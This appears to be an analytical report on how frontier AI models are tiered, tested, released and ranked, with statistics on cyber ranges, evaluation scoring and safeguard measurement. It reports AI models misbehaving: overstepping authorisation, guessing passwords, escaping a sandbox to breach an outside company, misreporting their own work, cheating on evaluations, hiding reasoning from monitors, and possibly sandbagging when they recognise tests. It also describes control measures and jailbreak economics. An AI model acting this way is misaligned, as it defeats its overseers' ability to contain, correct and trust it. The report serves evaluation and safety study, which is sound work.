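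In September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, 60 days after Opus 5. Anthropic found that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 therefore places it at CB-1 but not CB-2, the same as Opus 5. Even so, Anthropic applied Fable's expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5, which it had not done for Opus 5.

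### "Very low" and "low" alignment risk

Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" for Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. It released Opus 5.5 despite the higher risk rating.

In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the threat being rated as a model using powerful access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The risk depends on how inclined a model is to act this way, whether it could hide its actions, and how much access people give it.

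Anthropic rated Opus 5's risk "very low" by comparing the model with Fable 5. It had already rated Fable 5's risk "very low", though higher than that of any model before Mythos Preview. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, showed no new worrying tendencies, and was not good enough at covert action to undermine the earlier assessment. Anthropic's monitors did catch occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. An intermediate version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service, also tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic attributed such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and did not consider it a significant risk.

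Anthropic changed its risk rating to "low" in August. In July, it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explains in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that these disclosures made it less certain about its models' behaviour and led to the new rating. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the full case. Three weeks after the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its assessment "remains" low.

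So the two labels record how confident Anthropic was in July and then in September, and don't rank Opus 5.5 as riskier than Opus 5. If Anthropic had rated Opus 5 again in September, it would presumably have called its risk "low" too. Other evidence points the opposite way from the labels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model had the best results so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. But when Anthropic tested the models as agents without their production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That is mainly a misuse problem, which the alignment rating does not measure.

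Anthropic supports its "low" rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to be good at covert action, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that existing controls would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better during them.

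Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely to arise through customers' use of a model than through its own internal use. If that is right, withholding Opus 5.5 from customers while still using it internally would have removed only the smaller part of the risk.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had designated Critical in cybersecurity, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to allow more safety testing. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could ask for defensive help,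 such as a security review of code, but could not use the model to create exploits. Trusted Daybreak members would eventually be able to use the model for more complex work.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra, a Critical model, rested on both safeguards and behaviour. In its safety overview, OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk, and retested it against jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds. It also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within what users had authorised.

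Outside evidence on that last point was less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings may be correct, because a model can respect limits in ordinary coding work and ignore them during a simulated attack. If so, which model counts as "better aligned" depends on the situations a tester chooses.

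On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for how it told users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe, and its accounts of its own work were less reliable. OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline.

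The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, where a model gives up before finishing a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle completes more work, but it can also go past a limit its user has set. Such a model would probably score higher on an ordinary benchmark of completed tasks, even as it became harder to trust.

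This case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model because of its behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour separated two models in the same tier. Mint gives the tier of GPT-6 Astra, but neither OpenAI's public statements about shelving GPT-6.1 Astra nor the news reports above give a tier for GPT-6.1 Astra. It cannot have been in a higher cyber tier than GPT-6 Astra, because Critical is the top one, but it might have been in a lower one, or in a higher tier for another risk such as AI self-improvement.

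A company may keep using a model after shelving its release. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain says that internal development has to be safe too, but that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

### OpenAI's staged review

In November 2026, OpenAI published a fuller account of how it decides whether a model may advance to the next stage, and named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. OpenAI holds safety reviews between research, internal deployment (use by employees) and external deployment (use by outsiders). At these reviews, it considers whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access the model will have.

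During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In July, agents under test broke out of a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. It tests this isolation by having its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from.

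The isolation matters less once employees start using the model for practical work, because they can then give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, controls built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring for data leaks or attempts to bypass restrictions. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

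Besides capability, the reviews cover alignment, containment, access and monitorability. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If one model writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat and another cheats without writing it down, the first is more monitorable. Monitorability could separate two models in the same tier that misbehave equally often, because OpenAI would have a better chance of stopping the more monitorable one in time. It is a weak point for GPT-6 Astra, which Android Central described at launch as able to hide its reasoning from internal monitors.

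The staged review doesn't rank models, however. Each review is a pass-or-fail decision about one model at one level of access. Two models could pass by very different margins, or one could fail because its monitoring was poor and not because the model itself was worse. OpenAI has not published the passing standard as numbers or weights, so outsiders cannot work out those margins.

OpenAI also expects developers to support such decisions with safety cases, but it has not finished its method for these. In guidelines from 29 September, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. They did not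 cover internal or external deployment.

### How much can these cases prove?

These decisions suggest that a tier sets a minimum and that developers use other evidence to decide the rest. Critical status required OpenAI to have strong safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't determine which functions to release to the public and which to limit to trusted testers. CB-1 required a set of protections for both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Anthropic chose to add more for one of them.

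It is much harder to say how often this happens, because the known cases are not a fair sample. They come from two companies over about six months, and those companies chose what to disclose. Both publish long system cards for models they release, but for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release, the public has only press reports and a few remarks from one executive. If a company quietly drops a model for safety reasons, or releases one despite internal objections, outsiders may never find out.

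Outside testing has so far filled only part of the gap. METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten working days of access and no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). METR examined whether the model was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's AI research. It did not assess alignment or check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its work offers no independent support for the "low" rating.

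Commercial motives are also hard to separate from safety motives. Anthropic marketed Opus 5.5 as costing 40% less to run than Opus 5. In July, thezvi put the drop in how often the classifiers triggered from Fable to Opus 5 at 85%, which customers would welcome whatever its effect on risk. At OpenAI, a model that misreports its own work is both a safety problem and a poor product. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within days of admitting that its models had accessed US government websites, when another incident would have been especially damaging. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven, but it is a reason not to accept the company's account of its motives without other evidence.

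Neither company has published a formula for ranking these models, so an outsider cannot enter the test results and check whether the decision followed. Someone who knew only that Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on automated biology tests would probably have predicted, wrongly, that Opus 5 would get Fable's safeguards.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators that may produce better outside evidence. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal resources such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The announced projects concern how models behave and how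 well OpenAI monitors them, but don't include a review of its release decisions.

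## Can test results order models by dangerous capability?

Test results can order two models by dangerous capability when the gap between them is wide. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack in every uninterrupted run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Many comparisons are much closer, and published tests of those models tend to give an uncertain order or conflicting orders.

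### What the tests measure

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over a company's network, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Capture-the-flag tasks are smaller exercises in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text, so they test skills one at a time.

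Even a cyber range differs considerably from a real attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, explains that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A high score shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. The number of real organisations an attacker could breach also depends on their defences, the attacker's skill and the model's safeguards.

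Biology tests leave out more of the steps that lead to harm, because nobody can safely test the last stages of making a weapon. A model may answer questions about laboratory methods or plan an experiment, but a person would still have to do the laboratory work. Different biology tests can also rank the same models differently, as Anthropic's did for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

Human uplift trials measure how much an AI model helps people complete a task. Researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how many people in each group complete the task. Of these measures, uplift trials address misuse most directly, but they're a poor way to rank similar models because detecting a difference between them takes many participants. If 60% of people would complete a harmless laboratory task with one model and 50% with another, researchers would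 need about 390 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs the model six times on each and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

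P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

The order of two models can depend on the success rate the tester chooses. Suppose model X has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a shallow curve (*b* = 0.6), while model Y has a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a steeper curve (*b* = 1). X leads at 50%, but at 80% its horizon is about 1 hour and Y's is 1.5 hours. An attacker who can retry easily might prefer X, while one who gets a single attempt might prefer Y.

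METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a time horizon measures general technical ability more than danger. The same is true of composite indices. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model. This lets it place two models on one scale even if they took partly different tests. But a model could rise on such an index by improving only at mathematics, without getting any better at attacking networks.

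Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's time horizons and Epoch's index greatly overestimate the length of real research task that AI can complete. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's criticism is about the level of the scores, so a ranking could still be right if the tests overstated every model's ability equally. The variation between kinds of work is a bigger problem for rankings. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, so the choice of tasks could easily determine which of two models ranks higher.

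### Six successes against three

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for two leading models on a cyber range called The Last Ones. A newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to establish that Mythos Preview is twice as likely to finish the range.

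Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nine successes in 20 runs, six by Mythos Preview and three by GPT-5.5. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. The nine successes could fall among the 20 runs in 167,960 ways, all equally likely if the models were equal. Mythos Preview gets six or more of the successes in 31,060 of these, or 18.5%. Counting equally lopsided results in GPT-5.5's favour doubles the figure, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. To meet that threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes to GPT-5.5's three.

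The 95% confidence intervals show the same uncertainty, running from about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and from 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5.

An experiment of this size was never likely to settle the order. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, ten runs per model would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. The standard formula for the number of runs needed per model, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

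*n* ≈ [1.96 √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

where 0.45 is the average of the two rates. Fisher's test is more cautious than this formula assumes and would need nearly 50.

However, a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the models are equal. Someone who started out treating every possible success rate as equally likely for each model would end up about 90% confident that Mythos Preview's was higher. A developer might reasonably monitor Mythos Preview more closely on that basis. It would be a weaker reason to give the other model lighter safeguards, since there is still about a 10% chance that the order is wrong.

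AISI's other results don't all favour Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which Mythos Preview finished the range 3 times in 10 and GPT-5.5 twice, while GPT-5.5 did better on a set of capture-the-flag tasks. A chart in The Decoder shows both models averaging around 22 of the 32 steps. This average uses more of the information in each run than a count of complete successes because it includes partial progress, but it gives easy and hard steps equal weight.

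The figure for Mythos Preview rose from 3 to 6 because AISI tested a newer checkpoint. By itself, that improvement is as uncertain as the gap with GPT-5.5, but the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one never had. Two versions of a model with the same name may therefore differ as much as two models from rival companies, so anyone ranking models has to specify which checkpoint the ranking covers.

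More runs on The Last Ones would order models only on that attack. To generalise to other attacks, testers need more tasks. METR reports that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A test might contain tasks in those proportions, with the model having an even chance of succeeding on each mixed task. In that case, running each task six times instead of once would reduce the standard error of the average score by only about 15%, while using six times as many tasks would reduce it by 59%.

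AISI allows for both kinds of uncertainty in its cyber time horizons. It creates 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling the tasks and the runs, then recalculates the horizon for each one. The spread of the results gives the error band. Its charts of range results instead show the lowest and highest of the actual runs. The gap between those two tends to grow as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval shrinks.

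### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can't order models that all pass it. AISI measures time horizons with a set of cyber tasks, six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Removing the limit therefore eliminated the only difference between the two models on these tasks. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

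AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

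These two models share a tier because OpenAI considers both to meet its Critical cyber threshold, according to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* from CursDeGuvernare. Their success rates don't show which model is more capable. Even a perfect score over 11 or 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72% or 74%, so one model could still be noticeably more reliable than the other.

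The two models do differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 59 such attacks with the newer model and 23 with the older one. That difference matters at OpenAI's High threshold, where the main worry is the number of attacks, but it matters less at Critical, where the worry is what a single attack could do. The cost gap also depends partly on pricing, since OpenAI could narrow it by cutting the older model's price.

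A fault in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Because it affected both models, it doesn't obviously favour either, but the result shows little about which would be better at breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with internal access separately in the next version.

Making a test much harder can create the opposite problem, where every model scores zero. The results then show a limit the models share but don't rank them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of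 them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A test separates models best when they succeed on some tasks and fail on others.

### How the scoring rule changes the order

METR (2026) calculated three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it included exploits in some intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

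| How METR counts cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR had earlier put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Under the standard rule, Sol's point estimate is below that figure and close to Claude Opus 4.6's, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. Sol appears to be ahead under either of the other rules, but 71 or 270 hours would not prove that it had the longer horizon, because the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. According to The Decoder, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. METR calls none of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement.

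There is a case for each scoring rule. METR designed the tasks to measure whether a model can do the work, and stealing the answer doesn't show that it can. But an attacker would value the skill of finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment, and the standard rule gives the model no credit for it. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that rule is less neutral than it may seem. None of the rules can show whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly.

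METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A better comparison would therefore repeat the affected tasks for both models with clearer instructions and fewer exploitable bugs. How often a model cheats when it has the chance is also important, but it measures propensity, not ability.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR considered this evidence sufficient to place Sol below the next tier, although it was too weak to rank Sol against Mythos Preview.

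### Unequal attempts, budgets and filters

Developers differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's ability, a process called elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what eight companies reported about their 2025 models. It found no mention of elicitation methods from five of them, including Meta and xAI. Anthropic reported results from up to five attempts at each problem in some virology tests. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts in its capture-the-flag tests, and Google DeepMind used 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests.

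Ranking models by their published scores can put a weaker model first if it was given more attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 25% of the time would score 76% with five attempts, while a weaker model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 93% with 12.

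Even a single evaluator may not give every model the same number of runs or tokens. In AISI's April comparison on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview had ten runs with up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million, and the much older GPT-4o never got more than 10 million. AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets increased, and it said in its May post that recent models gained disproportionately from more tokens. Testing with a small budget may therefore miss most of the gap between an old model and a new one.

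It isn't clear what treating models equally in tests should mean. AISI uses a simple set-up and a fixed token limit for its time horizons to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the agent software that suits it. Using identical software may favour the model it was designed for. If testers tailor the software instead, a model may rank higher because its testers worked harder. Tailoring is more realistic for a ranking by danger, because attackers will look for whatever works, but testers then need to spend similar time and effort on each model and publish how much they spent.

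Safeguards left on during a test also bias its results. GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026, covers long tasks in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis found that safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Without the three fields where the filters were active (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), Astra ranked first. SemiAnalysis attributed Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to the model's looser filters.

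A ranking of dangerous capability needs cybersecurity and biology most, although a business choosing an assistant may reasonably leave those fields out. Testers would have to repeat the tasks in those fields with the filters off, as AISI did on Zero Energy. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that a model lacks the skill or that it refused the task.

### Models that recognise a test

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct for a model behaving differently because it recognises a test. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a set of tasks. One always performs as well as it can. The other recognises half of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails half of the recognised tasks it could solve, so it scores 45%. The gap would look like chance after ten runs, but after a thousand the testers would confidently rank the second model as less capable, even though the two are equally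 capable.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not report that the model had underperformed on purpose. METR also found cheating, which could raise a score depending on how testers count it, so awareness of a test can raise or lower a result.

Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought for this evaluation. They can also fine-tune a model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. These checks work best on a model that does little to hide its behaviour. METR warned that if future models showed far less bad behaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary test before release couldn't rule this out. Two models with the same score may therefore deserve different levels of confidence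 in a ranking, depending on how much access the testers had.

### Different tests at different laboratories

A developer usually tests its own models and has limited access to its rivals' unreleased ones. Independent evaluators could provide common tests, but their coverage is uneven. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol its standard suite of software tasks in June. In September, it tested Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. The results don't put the two models on one scale. METR's public list of time horizons, as updated on 8 May 2026, also had no figure for GPT-5.5, so it couldn't be used to compare that model with Mythos Preview.

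Governments have started testing models jointly. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a shared assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts several models' scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working exploit. The chart gives 95% confidence intervals, so readers can see which gaps might be due to chance. This format suits a ranking much better than a set of system cards, although ExploitBench covers only one part of a cyberattack.

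AISI has also said it expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which would allow a direct comparison between, for example, the Astra models and Anthropic's. The comparison would need to include the time and cost of each run, because models that also got perfect scores would otherwise be tied.

### When is an order credible?

To rank two models credibly, testers need to give both the same tasks, put comparable effort into eliciting each one's ability, and keep filters either on for both or off for both. Using the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise, because the effect of an unusually easy or hard task partly cancels out when testers compare scores task by task.

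The testers should choose the number of runs, the token budget and the rule for cheating before they see any results. Otherwise, they could pick the rule that gives the order they expected, as METR's three figures for Sol show. They should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the models' separate 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is clear, but it can also be clear when they overlap slightly. Testers also need a stricter standard for calling a difference real when they compare many models at once. Ten equally capable models form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level, about two of them would appear to differ by chance.

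The order should also hold across several tests of the same dangerous capability. The evidence that a model is ahead in cyber capability is stronger if it leads on cyber ranges, capture-the-flag tasks and exploit development than if it leads on a single range. If the order differs between tests, each model may be more dangerous for a different kind of attack.

On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A few runs are enough to establish a gap that wide. If Sol had failed all of only three attempts while Astra succeeded in all 11 of its own, the chance of that split between equally capable models would be 1 in 364. The order of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones remains uncertain, and the METR figures don't reliably order Mythos Preview and Sol. A ranking built on these results would therefore have gaps and ties. It would also show only which model was ahead, not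 how far either was from the next tier. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping between the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework and specific tests.

The cost of extra runs is a poor reason to leave close comparisons unsettled. At the median costs on Zero Energy, 42 runs of each Astra model would cost about $25,000, excluding staff time and equipment. Building a range that the next models won't all solve is much harder, as AISI found after five months of work.

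## Can capability, safeguards and behaviour be combined into one ranking?

Capability tests measure how much a model could help an attacker without safeguards. Most people use models with safeguards on, and a large enough difference in safeguards can reverse the ranking from capability tests.

In the invented example from the discussion of shared tiers, model A would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster without safeguards, and model B would add 9. If A's safeguards fail half the time and B's fail 1% of the time, A's residual risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points and B's is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 points. B would then be slightly safer to release, even though it is far more capable.

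For this to happen, B's safeguards must fail less than 1/45 as often as A's, because B starts with 45 times A's risk. In this case, B's failure rate would have to be below about 1.1%, which testers would find hard to establish. If they made 300 attempts to get past B's safeguards and three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%. B's residual risk could then be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26 points, a range that includes A's 0.1.

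The calculation also assumes that risk is proportional to the failure rate. That is reasonable for a casual user who asks once and gives up, but a determined attacker tries again. If the attempts are independent, two of them raise A's residual risk to 0.15 points and B's to 0.18, which makes B the riskier model again. With 100 attempts, A's is almost the full 0.2 and B's is 5.7. Attackers also share methods, and once a reliable one is public, the safeguards fail nearly every time for anyone who uses it.

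Developers can limit repeated attempts by banning suspicious accounts, and they can fix weaknesses as they find them. B's small advantage therefore depends on how well its developer monitors accounts and how quickly it fixes weaknesses, as well as on how often B's filters block a single request.

### How testers measure safeguards

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when testers try to get past its safeguards. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so some testers also count refusals of harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart. It ranks models by the average risk of their answers and shows the over-refusal score in parentheses beside the risk score. Readers can then see whether a model ranks well because it refuses too much, which they couldn't tell from a single combined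 score.

Safeguards that work in ordinary use may fail under attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them scored lower under attack than in the ordinary safety test. It calls this drop the "resilience gap". A ranking for severe risks should use results under attack, because people who want to cause severe harm are unlikely to stop at the first refusal.

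In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the non-profit research group FAR.AI measures a model's safeguards by how much it costs to defeat them. The group made the same number of attempts on each of four models to find universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for each above $14,200.

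These prices clearly put Grok and Gemini below the other two models, but they don't show how Fable and Sol compare, because each has only a lower bound. Estimating residual risk from a price also requires assumptions about the attackers, because $14,200 would deter most individuals but hardly a well-funded criminal group. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, so a model that passes is not necessarily secure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

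A safeguard can also be strong under one form of access and weak under another. In October, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but it might not remain so after fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do. A ranking by safeguards therefore has to specify how people will access each model.

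### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much harm they make possible, so counting them is a poor way to compare safeguards. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards.

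Raters score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components, two for severity and two for likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the components in detail.

| Component | What it measures | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools already offer | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
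| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Needs steering by someone with a lot of expertise | Lets a novice run an automated operation with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

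Raters then add the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how high or low the rating can go. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating, however easy it is to find and use, while a large gain keeps the rating up even if the other scores are low. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary platform policies and security ratings.

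The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic worked on with its Glasswing partners and published when it made Fable 5 available again. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum but found no confirmation that the company helped write the new draft.

Adding the scores creates the problem that Krisper found with other ordered ratings, because the step from 0 to 1 may not equal the step from 2 to 3. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope, and 0 for both ease of deployment and ease of discovery, while another scores 3 for gain, 0 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery. Both total 6, but a developer might respond to them differently, because the first gives a few experts almost everything the model can do and the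 second lets novices do one thing.

The framework rates jailbreaks rather than models, and its most important component, gain, is hard to compare across models. A gain of 3 means that the jailbreak restores roughly the ability the model would have without safeguards, but that ability may be modest in one model and exceptional in another. The lower end of the scale also shifts as generally available models and tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores 2 today might score 0 in 2028 even if neither it nor the model changes. To be compared, two models would need ratings made against the same baseline at about the same time.

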